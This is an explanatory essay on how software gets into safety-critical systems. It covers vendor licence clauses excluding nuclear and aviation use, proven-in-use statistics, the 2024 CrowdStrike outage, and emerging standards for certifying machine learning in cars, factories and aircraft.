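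Outsiders can read most of the rules in both fields, though RTCA charges for DO-178C. Aviation rulemaking is also public. For example, the FAA proposed limiting the chance of every significant hidden failure to 1 in 1,000 where practical. The avionics maker Garmin objected that this could be burdensome, and other regulators asked for a closer match with Europe's rules. The FAA published their arguments and moved the general limit into guidance, keeping it in the rule only for catastrophes that result from two failures.

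The evidence for a particular product is much harder to get. Aircraft makers treat their safety assessments as confidential, and the public learned how Boeing had classified MCAS only after the accidents. The Air Force publishes its software manual without restrictions but does not publish the analyses of its nuclear weapons. The Patriot's clock error became widely known through a report that Congress requested after the deaths at Dhahran.

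## How vendors came to exclude nuclear, aviation and weapons use

Builders of flight computers and reactor protection systems must supply evidence for a stated use. Most makers of chips and software sell to anyone, and may never learn what a customer builds with the product. Some began to list uses they would not support. One chipmaker's 1984 list covered medical devices, and by 1996 a software company's list included reactors, aircraft and weapons.

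### Chips in life-support devices

National Semiconductor's *1984 National MOS Memory Databook*, a catalogue of memory chips, has a "life support policy" near the front. Customers needed written approval from the company's president to use the chips as critical components in life-support devices. The policy covered surgical implants and devices that both sustain life and would probably injure the user if they failed. A component was critical if its failure could make the device fail or become less safe.

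The company's president, Charles Sporck, wrote on the catalogue's opening page that its quality and reliability were "second to none", so the policy doesn't imply that the company thought its chips were poor. Chip failures are largely random, so a maker can measure their rate, and the catalogue has a section on reliability. But the company couldn't know how a customer would design a pacemaker around its chips, and requiring approval gave it a chance to ask.

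### The Java clause, part by part

The workstation maker Sun Microsystems released the Java programming language in 1995. Sun included no exclusion clause in its early licences, such as *HotJava(tm) Version pre-Beta1* (1995), which covered a test version of its web browser, and the *Java(tm) Binary Code License* (1996). Netscape's licence for version 1.2 of its browser had none either.

The clause was in place by 11 March 1996, when Sun licensed Java to Microsoft under Sun Microsystems' *Technology License and Distribution Agreement* (1996). Seven weeks later, on 1 May, Sun used nearly the same text in Sun Microsystems' *Java Internal Noncommercial Use Source License* (1996), which let people study and adapt Java's source code. Section 6.2 of that licence has five parts:

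1. A statement of fact: the software "is not fault-tolerant".
2. A statement of intended use: Sun did not design, manufacture or intend it for "on-line control equipment in hazardous environments requiring fail-safe performance". The examples are nuclear facilities, aircraft navigation or communication, air traffic control, life-support machines and weapons. Sun called these "High Risk Activities".
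3. A warranty disclaimer: Sun does not warrant that the software is fit for such activities.
4. A promise by the user not to use, distribute or resell it for them.
5. A duty to pass on the notice, meaning the statements of fact and intended use, to anyone who receives programs compiled from the code.

An engineer would object to how Sun combined the first two parts, because equipment can be fail-safe without being fault-tolerant. Some of Sun's examples, such as aircraft navigation and life-support machines, also need more than fail-safe performance.

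Much of section 6.2 was also redundant. The licence allowed users to run the software only for internal evaluation, research and education, which already ruled out controlling a reactor with it. Sun had also disclaimed all warranties and refused to pay any damages. The clause mattered more for the compiled programs, because users could give those away, but they had to pass on only the notice and not the promise.

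In its contract with Sun, Microsoft promised only not to "knowingly" use Java for high-risk activities, a qualification missing from the public licence. Sun made the same promise about Microsoft's own version of Java, which the contract required Microsoft to deliver. The contract specified in advance that this version "shall not be fault-tolerant". If Sun's standard terms came to permit further high-risk activities, Microsoft's rights would change automatically.

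The notice appeared in the Windows 95 licence because Microsoft had to pass it on. Tech Monitor hoped the warning was "not the only thing restraining the power industry" from running nuclear plants on Java. Later copies of the notice added that Sun had required Microsoft by contract to include it, and one copy was still in a product manual in March 2011.

### A shorter list with a wider reach

Sun soon had a shorter version. Sun Microsystems' *Java Developer's Kit Version 1.0.2 Binary Code License* (1996) bears the mark "9-6-96", presumably 6 September 1996. In it, Sun stated that it had not designed or intended the software for two kinds of use:

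- the on-line control of aircraft or air traffic, or aircraft navigation or communications
- the "design, construction, operation or maintenance of any nuclear facility"

The user still promised not to use or redistribute the software for these purposes. By 29 April 1997, this wording had replaced section 6.2 in the source licence too (Sun Microsystems, *JDK Version 1.1.x Internal Noncommercial Use Source License*, 1997).

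The new, shorter version omits weapons, life support, fault tolerance and the general definition of a dangerous use, but it excludes more uses at nuclear plants than the long version from May. The long version concerned equipment that controls something dangerous, whereas the short one would also cover a program that schedules the repainting of a reactor building.

Acorn, a British computer maker, repeated the short text for Java 1.0.2 and added that customers could not use it for operations "of any critical nature". In *Java's capabilities*, Hermann (1998) quoted it "for the record" to a newsgroup for Ada, a language common in aircraft and weapons. Sun Microsystems' licence for an operating system, *Solaris for PC's and Desktops*, has almost the same list, but it is undated and may have come before or after the Java licence.

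Sun later dropped aviation from many of its licences as well. In one, which covers a Java file that formats text, "High Risk Activities" means only nuclear facilities (ScanCode LicenseDB, *Sun No High Risk Activities License*).

### One word in the open-source licences

Sun also added a sentence about nuclear use to the licence for some of its open-source software. The original BSD licence is a short text that lets anyone use, change and share a program. In Sun's version, the user also accepts that the program is "not designed, licensed or intended" for nuclear facilities, whether to help design and build them or to run and maintain them. SPDX's catalogue of standard licences lists this version as the *BSD 3-Clause No Nuclear License*.

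The word "licensed" in Sun's clause caused trouble because, under the Open Source Definition and the similar guidelines of the Debian project, a licence may not exclude a field of activity. Volunteers at Debian and Fedora, which both distribute versions of the Linux operating system, had to decide whether Sun had prohibited nuclear use or only warned against it.

Callaway (2008), in *xmlroff BSD with usage restriction*, called the wording a "show stopper" for Fedora. Debian's volunteers debated it in *Java3D license incompatible with DFSG?* (2012), where Steve Langasek read it as a warranty disclaimer, meaning that government regulators had not approved the software for nuclear use. Eric Smith replied that only the licence gives anyone permission to use the software, and that Sun had expressly withheld that permission for one field. Another participant asked who was supposed to have done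 the licensing, since the wording named no one.

Smith's reading fits the wording better, because "licensed" in a copyright licence normally refers to the copyright holder's permission. Langasek's reading is possible, since people in the nuclear industry commonly use "licensing" to mean a regulator's approval. Bourg (2014), in *libjava3d contain is non-free codes (BSD + additional restriction)*, also took "licensed" to mean officially certified, and cited a European document on licensing reactor software.

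Fedora took a simpler approach and asked for the word "licensed" to be removed. Sun had already dropped it for JavaCC, a programming tool, and Callaway (2012), in *Java3D license anti-nuclear clause*, confirmed that this had settled the matter. ScanCode LicenseDB's *BSD 3-Clause No Nuclear Warranty* has the shortened wording, "not designed or intended". Sun Microsystems' *dlj 1.1*, another Java licence, also omits "licensed".

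The change did not end the confusion. Oracle, which bought Sun in 2010, restored the word "licensed" in a 2014 version, which ScanCode LicenseDB lists as *Oracle BSD-Style with Nuclear Restrictions*. When Hrončok asked Fedora in 2021 about a file that used the word, someone replied that the drafters had probably chosen the wording carefully to avoid restricting use.

### Oracle, Amazon and CrowdStrike

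Oracle took a different approach in its product manuals. In one manual, Oracle (2015) states that it did not develop the product for "inherently dangerous applications", including any that may create a risk of injury. It does not forbid such uses, but customers who choose them must take "all appropriate fail-safe, backup, redundancy, and other measures", and Oracle disclaims liability for any damage. This is closer to engineering practice than Sun's text, because a designer can sometimes make a safe system out of ordinary parts.

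Amazon's 2016 terms for Lumberyard, software for making video games, stated that it was not intended for safety-critical systems such as medical equipment, autonomous vehicles, nuclear facilities or live combat. The terms lifted this exclusion if the US Centers for Disease Control certified an outbreak that made corpses rise and eat the living. Amazon called the exclusion a "restriction", although it only stated what the software was not intended for. The joke shows that at least one drafter expected people to skip such clauses, or hoped to reward those who read them.

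CrowdStrike is a security company whose faulty update crashed computers around the world in 2024. Section 8.6 of its *Terms and Conditions* repeats much of Sun's language, including "not fault-tolerant" and "fail-safe performance", and adds that the products are not "for use" in a list of dangerous settings. The next sentence makes customers responsible for safe use "in such applications and installations", which seems to allow some use there. CrowdStrike's separate list of prohibited conduct, which includes reverse engineering and publishing performance data, does not mention these settings.

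| Terms | Uses named | Forbids the use? | Disclaims responsibility? | Leaves safety to the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Semiconductor, 1984 | Life support | Yes, without written approval | In general terms | No |
| Sun Microsystems, source licence, May 1996 | Nuclear, aviation, life support, weapons and similar | Yes | Specifically for these uses | No |
| Sun Microsystems, Java 1.0.2, September 1996 | Nuclear, aviation | Yes | In general terms | No |
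| BSD with "licensed" | Nuclear | Disputed | In general terms | No |
| BSD without "licensed" | Nuclear | No | In general terms | No |
| Oracle, 2015 | Any dangerous application | No | Specifically for these uses | Yes |
| Amazon Lumberyard, 2016 | Medical, transport, nuclear, combat and similar | Unclear | In general terms | No |
| CrowdStrike | Nuclear, aviation, life support, weapons and similar | Unclear | In general terms | Yes |

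### Why Sun wrote it

Sun's licences give no reason for the clause. The best evidence of its purpose is its position in Sun's contract with Microsoft, under the heading "Limitation of Liability". The companies agreed that the section's provisions "allocate the risks" between them. Elsewhere, Microsoft agreed to defend Sun against product liability claims over Microsoft's products, with no upper limit, while Sun's promises to defend Microsoft were capped at $17.5 million. The companies were plainly thinking about who would pay if a product hurt someone. The high-risk clause does not mention any test or accident.

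Other explanations are guesses. A participant in the Debian debate supposed, after admittedly limited research, that Sun's lawyers had invented the nuclear sentence and that other projects had copied it. Langasek and Bourg guessed that it was about regulators' approval. A technical reason is also plausible, because early Java programs paused at unpredictable moments to reclaim memory, which is a serious fault in a program that has to respond within a fixed time. But this would not explain why Sun used almost the same list for Solaris, or why it removed weapons and life support within months.

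### What the clause reveals about reliability

One can read the phrase "not designed or intended" in an exclusion clause as a truthful statement that the vendor lacks evidence its software is fit for the excluded uses. Under the standards for reactors and aircraft, acceptance of software depends largely on how it was developed. A vendor without traceable requirements or independent checks therefore cannot show that its program is fit for a reactor, however well it runs in an office. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a program's reliability also depends on where it is used. A vendor of general-purpose software has probably not tested it in a reactor.

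The history fits less well with a stronger reading, that the clause marks a product as unreliable. Sun attached no such clause to its pre-beta browser but attached one to finished versions of Java, which were presumably more reliable. It used similar sentences for a programming language, an operating system and a file that formats text. The contract with Microsoft described software that Microsoft had yet to deliver.

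CrowdStrike's section 8.6 appears to have been copied hastily. Sun had excluded "aircraft navigation or communication systems". CrowdStrike lists "communication systems" as a separate item, after aircraft navigation and nuclear facilities, so the exclusion seems to cover every telephone company. CrowdStrike also describes all its "Offerings" as "not fault-tolerant", although it defines them to include training courses and consultants' services.

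If vendors include the clause regardless of their software's quality, finding it in a licence should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often the product fails. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a program is reliable enough for some purpose. Suppose 95% of vendors of reliable enough programs use the clause, and 98% of vendors of less reliable ones. On finding the clause, the buyer should lower the estimate to about 49%. These percentages are invented, but any two similar rates of use would give much the same result.

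The phrase "not fault-tolerant" is more informative than the rest of the clause if the vendor has checked that it is true, because it describes a design that engineers can inspect. The rest of the clause means in practice that the buyer should not expect a safety case from the vendor. Anyone who wants to use the product in a dangerous setting will have to produce one themselves, or design the system so that its safety does not depend on the product.

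## How general-purpose software gets into critical systems anyway

An exclusion clause doesn't physically stop anyone from using the product. Standards for industry, medicine, nuclear power and aviation all include ways to accept software that wasn't developed to a safety standard. Writing every operating system from scratch would be expensive and would discard programs with long records of good service. Other general-purpose software enters critical systems without going through any such process, for example when someone installs it on an office computer that an emergency call centre comes to depend on.

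### Proven in use

IEC 61508 allows a developer to rely on existing software because of its record, if that record is long enough to make the software "proven in use". An annex published by IEC (2000) sets out how much failure-free operation each SIL needs. The first three columns below give its figures for 95% confidence, and the last shows how long a product with 10,000 copies running day and night would take to collect the hours:

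| SIL | Failure-free demands | Failure-free hours, for continuous use | Time with 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 3 million | 12.5 days |
| 2 | 3,000 | 30 million | 125 days |
| 3 | 30,000 | 300 million | 3.4 years |
| 4 | 300,000 | 3 billion | 34 years |

For 99% confidence, the figures are about half as large again. The arithmetic is the same as for testing, but with field service in place of the test. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* points out that the table uses the strictest failure rate in each SIL band, perhaps because one component should account for only a tenth of the failures allowed for the whole safety function. The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, requires only 70% confidence, which would reduce 30 million hours to 12 million.

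The hours count only if they all come from the same version of the software, with similar inputs, and the supplier has an effective system for recording failures. Recording failures is harder than it looks because, as Analog Devices notes, backup equipment can hide them and people are used to tolerating software glitches that quickly disappear.

Poor reporting can invalidate the calculation. A product that fails on average once in 10 million hours has only a 5% chance of running for 30 million hours without a failure. If customers report only one failure in ten, the same product has a 74% chance of having no reported failures in that time.

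### Whether the new use resembles the old one

Even a failure-free record is evidence only about the conditions in which the software ran. Ladkin's *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (2013) illustrates this with a hypothetical temperature sensor whose software has run for more than half a million hours on 100 sensors without a dangerous failure. That record supports 99% confidence in a rate below one failure in 100,000 hours, the most lenient limit for SIL 1.

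The supplier then has to replace a discontinued chip, and the new one is more sensitive to heat. In the old plants, extreme heat occurred only in emergencies, after which the plant shut down and the sensor restarted. A new customer's plant gets that hot every day. The new chips raise four errors at once, which the program has never had to handle, and the third time this happens, the errors overflow the log. In the old plants, a restart had always cleared the log in time, but in the new plant the sensor fails about once a fortnight.

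The test in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is whether the new use is "sufficiently similar" to the old one. The assessor in Ladkin's story decided that it was, because the temperatures were within the sensor's specification. A statistician would have asked whether extreme temperatures were as frequent as before.

Developers may not know which conditions affect their software. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) describes a real program whose developers told assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Ariane 5's guidance program had flown successfully on Ariane 4, whose flight path never produced numbers large enough to crash it. In an email discussion among safety engineers, *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, Bishop (2013) called it "pretty tricky" to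 show that two environments are the same, and doubted whether a record of past use supports any claim if they differ.

The objection is strongest for operating systems, although the IEC annex calls its method "particularly appropriate" for them. An operating system may run for months, and what it does next can depend on everything that has happened since it started. A single trial is therefore a whole run from start-up to shutdown, and hardly any two runs receive the same inputs in the same order. Ladkin considers it "close to infeasible" to establish their reliability this way. Assessors nonetheless report that a sizeable number of developers want to enter their operating hours and read off a SIL, according to *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015).

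The method works much better for a small protection program that starts from the same state each time, reads a few measurements, acts and resets. Each demand is then a separate trial, and engineers can compare the old inputs with the new ones. When critics called this kind of statistical model "flawed", Ladkin (2022) replied in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that their examples did not meet the model's conditions. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but the method is still least useful for the large programs that people most want to reuse.

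### Nuclear parts, medical devices and aircraft

A US nuclear plant can buy an ordinary commercial part and "dedicate" it to a safety function. The plant, or a company working for it, first identifies the characteristics the part needs to do its job, then verifies them by testing the part, surveying the supplier's quality controls, inspecting the work during manufacture or examining the performance record of the supplier and the part. For a digital controller, one of these characteristics is dependability. Engineers can't measure this on the finished controller, so they must examine how the vendor wrote and tested the program and how the vendor handles bug reports.

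Whoever dedicates the part also takes on the legal duty to report its defects to the NRC. Since 2022 the NRC has accepted a certificate of compliance with IEC 61508 in place of some of the plant's own survey work. This makes it much easier to buy from a vendor that already has such a certificate.

Medical device makers follow IEC 62304, which uses the term "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) for ready-made software not developed for medical devices and for older software without adequate development records. Despite the name, the manufacturer often knows where the software came from. If a failure could contribute to an injury, the manufacturer has to specify what the SOUP must do and what it needs to run, record the exact version, and check the supplier's published list of bugs for any that could cause harm.

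None of this requires much evidence about how the supplier wrote the SOUP, so the rest of the device has to guard against unknown faults it may contain. The maker of an infusion pump that runs on a commercial operating system might add a separate circuit that stops the motor when the drug flows too fast, a kind of protection that AECL left out of the Therac-25.

In aviation, DO-178C lets an applicant offer "product service history" as an alternative way to meet some objectives, if the regulator agrees. The applicant has to show that it controlled versions and recorded problems properly, and that the earlier use was similar. The objection about new conditions applies fully here. Service history is more plausible for filling gaps in a development record than for replacing one that never existed.

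### Walls inside the computer

Another approach is to let ordinary software into the system but prevent it from interfering with the critical part. The IEC annexes recommend deciding early whether the two can be kept separate, and note that a clear separation reduces the testing needed. The simplest way to separate them is to use two computers. Partitioning achieves something similar on one computer, using a specialised operating system such as Wind River's VxWorks 653 or Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178. Both follow the aviation specification ARINC 653.

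The operating system divides memory and processor time among the programs. Each program has its own area of memory, and the processor blocks any attempt to write outside it. Each program has fixed turns in a repeating schedule. In a cycle of 100 milliseconds, flight control might get 40, the cockpit display 30 and a maintenance log 20, leaving 10 unused. If the log program gets stuck in a loop, a hardware timer ends its turn after 20 milliseconds, and flight control starts on time. Programs can exchange data only through channels that the designers set up in advance.

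Developers can then write the maintenance log to level D and flight control to level A. The operating system has to meet level A because everything depends on it to keep the programs separate. This is feasible because such an operating system is far smaller than Windows or Linux.

Partitioning doesn't stop a program from sending a wrong number through a permitted channel, so the critical program has to check what it receives or not use it for anything important. On processors with several cores, programs running at the same moment also compete for shared memory and can slow each other down. The FAA issued guidance on this in 2024. If the processor burns out, every partition on it stops, so aircraft still carry several computers.

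### Linux in 2026

Linux has run on an enormous number of machines, but it is large, constantly changing and written by thousands of people who were not following IEC 61508. In 2019 the Linux Foundation started a project called ELISA to help companies certify systems that use Linux. *The Linux Foundation Launches ELISA Project Enabling Linux In Safety-Critical Systems* (Olin, 2019) names Arm, BMW Car IT and Toyota among the companies joining, and an earlier effort called SIL2LinuxMP as one of the project's foundations.

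Seven years later, ELISA offers shared tools and methods but no certified Linux. *ELISA Project Overview* (Ahmann, 2026) lists the project's limits. It cannot make a company's system safe, relieve the company of its legal obligations, or create a separate version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for safety-critical use. Ahmann briefly explains the last limit by referring to continuous improvement, and a separate kernel would have trouble keeping up with corrections to the main one. The ELISA Project describes its aim as helping companies show that "a specific Linux-based system" meets the requirements.

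The ELISA Project (2026) reported that at the annual update in February, a Boeing engineer described the use of Linux in aerospace and another speaker covered a version for spacecraft. In July, the project publicised a May talk on the "final phase" of safety work on Xen, an open-source program that can keep Linux and other operating systems separate on one computer. The talk's title mentions test coverage and "residual gaps", so the work was not finished.

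Companies also sell their own products. In 2024 the car software company Elektrobit announced that the German testing organisation TÜV Nord had positively assessed its Linux product for uses up to SIL 2. The product relies on a separate layer beneath Linux to supervise it. This seems the most promising approach for now, because the assessor has to trust a small supervisor rather than tens of millions of lines of kernel code.

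### A certified version beside an ordinary one

Some vendors exclude dangerous uses of one product and sell another product for those uses. Nvidia's licence for CUDA, its software for running calculations on graphics chips, states that Nvidia has not tested or certified it for systems whose failure could threaten life, such as aircraft electronics and autonomous vehicles. Nvidia also sells DriveOS, an operating system for cars that it develops to ISO 26262.

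FreeRTOS, a free operating system for small devices, is licensed "as is". WITTENSTEIN High Integrity Systems sells SAFERTOS, which works on the same model but which the company redeveloped for certification to IEC 61508. The buyer receives the source code, requirements, design documents, tests, test results and a safety manual. Such a manual sets out the conditions under which the certificate holds, such as which processor to use and which settings to avoid.

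The buyer pays mainly for evidence. SAFERTOS may well fail less often than FreeRTOS, but the certificate doesn't measure the difference. The certificate covers only one component, so the buyer still needs a safety case for the whole machine.

### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's terms exclude dangerous uses of its products, yet hospitals, airlines and emergency services had installed its Falcon software on computers they needed every day. Falcon watches for signs of an attack, and part of it runs in the Windows kernel, where a mistake can crash the whole computer, not just one program. To respond quickly to new attacks, CrowdStrike sends out detection rules as data files, which change what Falcon looks for without changing its code.

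CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount:

1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20.
2. All the test rules, and the first ones sent to customers, accepted any value for the 21st input. The program therefore never tried to read it.
3. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value there. An automatic checker approved it, because the checker also expected 21 inputs.
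4. Falcon looked for the 21st item in a list of 20 and read memory beyond the end of the list. It had no check to prevent this, and Windows crashed.

Falcon loads early when a computer starts, to catch malware that does the same. Many computers therefore crashed again every time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that kept crashing could not reliably download the correction. In many cases someone had to go to the machine, start it in a restricted mode and delete the file. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back in contact with CrowdStrike.

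Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed. The Congressional Research Service's *IT Outage from CrowdStrike's Update* (2024) noted that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the crashed computers belonged to large organisations with important services.

Falcon had passed a Microsoft certification programme. The tests covered only the data files that were current when CrowdStrike submitted each version. CrowdStrike correctly maintains that these files are configuration data, not code, but one of them still determined whether the program crashed.

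The outage is also a good test of the case against counting hours. Running Falcon on 8.5 million computers for 23 days without trouble would have produced 4.7 billion hours, more than the IEC annex requires for SIL 4 at 99% confidence. The miscount had been in the program for five months, but those hours would have given no evidence about a rule that used the 21st input, because no customer had received such a rule. An assessor who treated each new data file as a new version, or as a change of inputs, would not have counted the earlier hours.

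### What the outage did to services

Delta Air Lines was the worst-hit airline. The insurance trade magazine CLM cites estimates that Delta accounted for about 70% of the flight cancellations, and reports that its disruption lasted more than five days, compared with three at United. Lawsuits followed. CLM also lists operators of 911, the US emergency number, among those affected. The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* reports that the telephone networks kept working, so people could still place calls, and that the problems were in the computers that public safety agencies used.

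A spare computer was no help if it also ran Windows and Falcon, because it had the same fault and received the same file. Macs and Linux machines did not crash. A call centre that had a few of these, or a practised routine for working on paper, had the kind of diversity that Sizewell B's designers deliberately built in. The Safety Critical Systems Club, a British association of engineers, expected direct effects on safety, such as delayed treatments, and asked where the "workarounds, backups and alternate systems" had been.

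In *Crowdstrike's crowd strike*, posted to a mailing list for safety engineers the day after the outage, Netter (2024) quoted the "not fault-tolerant" clause. Netter asked whether a product becomes safety-critical once its failure can strand millions of exhausted people in crowds where some may get hurt, even if nobody intended it for that role. Bennett (2024) replied that developers should assess risks and reduce hazards for all software.

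IEC 61508 gives a fairly clear answer to Netter's question. Software is safety-critical if a dangerous outcome depends on it, whatever its licence states. But the standard leaves the hazard analysis to whoever is responsible for the equipment, and a call centre may never have thought of its desktop computers as safety equipment. Bennett's proposal would put more of the work on the vendor. It would probably have caught a missing check on the length of a list, though no vendor can assess every use customers might find for its product.

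### Patching against approval

Safety approval normally applies to a fixed version of a program. The IEC annexes advise developers to work out what a change affects, and then recheck the changed part, every affected part or the entire system. A proven-in-use claim is even harder to maintain after a change, because a corrected program is a new version with no operating record. With 10,000 copies in service, a product needs 125 days to collect the operating hours required for SIL 2. If its vendor issues a security patch every 30 days, each version collects less than a quarter of those hours before the next one replaces it.

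Leaving the program alone is also dangerous if attackers can reach it, and AI is now finding flaws faster. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report, describe AI-assisted discoveries in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and in Java. Both led to urgent calls to install updates. The same report covers a run of outages in November 2026:

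| Date | What stopped or slowed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft email and workplace tools | In part, a failure during a server upgrade, involving a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
| 13 November | US flight departures, for more than four hours | A malfunction in the FAA's network |
| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware systems |
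| 17 November | Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency | Trouble during scheduled maintenance, which the director of national intelligence attributed to security patching |

The government and the companies reported no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them, and Microsoft stated that AI had not caused its outage. Only the NSA outage has a stated connection to security patches. Microsoft did not explain what its network fix was for. These public statements are short and much less detailed than CrowdStrike's analysis, so they show that changes to working systems can cause outages but not that faster patching has made outages more common.

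Vendors can reduce the conflict by releasing updates in stages. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1% of the computers that crashed, it would have disabled 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and lets customers choose when to receive new rules. But the last customers to receive an update stay exposed to a new attack for longer.

Rules can also allow an alternative to patching. North American grid operators have 35 days to evaluate a new security patch for their important control systems, and another 35 to install it or adopt a plan to reduce the risk in some other way, such as cutting off the attacker's path. A reactor protection system that only sends data out needs patches less urgently than a computer that reads email, and its owner can keep the approved version for years. The owner loses that option if someone later connects the system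 to the office network for convenience.

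## How standards are being extended to machine learning

The standards for control software judge a program largely by how people wrote and checked it. In machine learning, people write the training procedure, but a computer derives the program's behaviour from examples. The result is usually a neural network, which turns inputs into outputs through long chains of multiplication and addition. During training, a computer gradually adjusts the network's weights, the numbers it multiplies by, until the outputs match a large set of examples.

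### Why a trained network does not fit the older rules

In software written to DO-178C, a reviewer can trace the rule against extending the flaps above 250 knots to the line of code that checks the airspeed. If engineers trained a network to do the same job, the number 250 would probably appear nowhere in it. Thousands of weights would each contribute slightly to the cut-off, and to everything else the network does. A reviewer couldn't trace the requirement to any one of them, or show that a weight served no requirement and should be removed.

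Measuring code coverage doesn't help much either. The code that runs a network is short and does nearly the same arithmetic for every input. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage. The mistakes are in the weights, and a test can use every weight without revealing them.

A neural network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is also uncertain. A network trained on pictures of runways in daylight will still produce an answer for a wet motorway at dusk, and nothing in the calculation marks that answer as unreliable. Once training has stopped, the network gives the same output every time for the same input, so its failures are systematic and every copy shares them.

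As with other software, developers can test a network to measure how often it is wrong, provided that the test pictures are independent and resemble those it will process in service. This is hard to ensure, as it was for Ladkin's temperature sensor. Even a low error rate may be too high. If a camera takes ten pictures a second, one error in 1,000 pictures means an error every 100 seconds on average.

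### Factories and nuclear plants

IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above in a single row of the 2010 edition's software tables. The row covers only programs that diagnose and correct faults while the equipment is running, though people sometimes cite it as a ban on AI in safety functions. The accompanying description is about rules derived from a specification, not trained networks. A developer may also use a technique that is "not recommended" after justifying it to the assessor. The rest of the tables are a bigger obstacle to a neural network, because they assume a design that people can read.

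A technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as TR 5469, addresses the subject directly. It separates three situations:

- AI carries out part of a safety function.
- An ordinary safety function protects people from equipment that AI controls.
- Engineers use AI to design a safety function.

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet the existing safety standards. Class II cannot fully meet them, but engineers can identify other methods that would give enough assurance. For Class III, nobody knows of such methods. A short decision tree that an engineer can read in full would probably be in Class I, while a large network that interprets video might be in Class II or III, depending on its job. This is a sensible start, but someone still has to decide whether the methods for a Class II system are sufficient, which is the main difficulty.

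The report has no binding requirements. ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Comments on the draft of the examples, *Artificial intelligence*, Part 3, closed on 11 April 2026.

The EU's Machinery Regulation is binding law and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, and requires an outside body to assess them. It also requires that self-evolving control systems keep a machine within its defined task and movement space. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", which leaves some doubt about whether the term covers a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory.

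Nuclear regulators have so far published principles for using AI. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the American, British and Canadian regulators advise developers to consider how serious a failure would be and how much the AI decides without a person. They recommend applying established engineering principles, such as separation and diversity, and paying attention to the people involved and the AI's whole life cycle. The paper doesn't specify what evidence would justify using a neural network in a reactor protection system.

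### Road vehicles

Carmakers already had two relevant standards. ISO 26262 deals with faults in a car's electronics and software. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough, as when low sun dazzles a camera. A neural network that fails to detect a pedestrian is closer to the second case, since the failure can occur without a broken part or a coding error. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI.

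The document also covers value alignment, which it defines as AI behaviour matching "human values" and "the expected human intent of the system" (quoted in Feakins, Habli and colleagues, *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, 2026). The document's suggested measures include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and reward modelling, which trains a system towards the answers people prefer. Feakins and colleagues, who work at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, observe that it gives the subject only a few short sections. A carmaker that buys a general-purpose model also has little control over its training. The carmaker's only option may be to write instructions in plain text, which Feakins and colleagues regard as unproven for safety-critical work until someone tests them in the intended setting.

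### Aviation starts with the less dangerous uses

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, say that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) prefers to write general rules before it approves products, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual products and generalise later.

In November 2025, EASA responded to the EU's AI Act by publishing its first proposed AI rules, which are general specifications for "AI trustworthiness". Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA's responses were still pending in September and that a second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation.

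EASA also publishes guidance that divides AI into levels by the role people play. Level 1 assists a person, level 2 makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight, and level 3 operates with little or no human intervention (EASA, 2026). The March 2024 guidance covers levels 1 and 2. In June, EASA released a draft that adds level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards (EASA, 2026).

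The industry is writing its own standard through SAE International and EUROCAE, the same kind of joint effort that produced DO-178C. It will be called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the two bodies, reports that the first ballot drew about 1,800 comments and gives June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, with a later target of 31 December 2026. A study of reinforcement learning was due in mid-2027.

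The draft goes no higher than design assurance level C, so it can't be used where a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. It also covers only supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer, and only networks that stop learning before they enter service. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept AI within much the same limits. They say the FAA's 2024 roadmap also starts with "learned" systems and leaves those that continue "learning" for later.

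These limits keep neural networks out of the most critical flight controls for now. They also exclude many commercial AI products, because the owner has no fixed version to submit for approval. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that an application may depend on a model that another company maintains and can update without the application owner's control.

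### What a developer has to produce

Suppose that a company trains a network to find the runway in pictures from an aircraft's camera and mark it on the pilot's display. Under EASA's March 2024 guidance, the company should produce, among other things:

1. A plan for "learning assurance", which explains how it will train the network and find errors in the result.
2. Requirements for the network, including its accuracy, its security and the detection of inputs unlike the training data.
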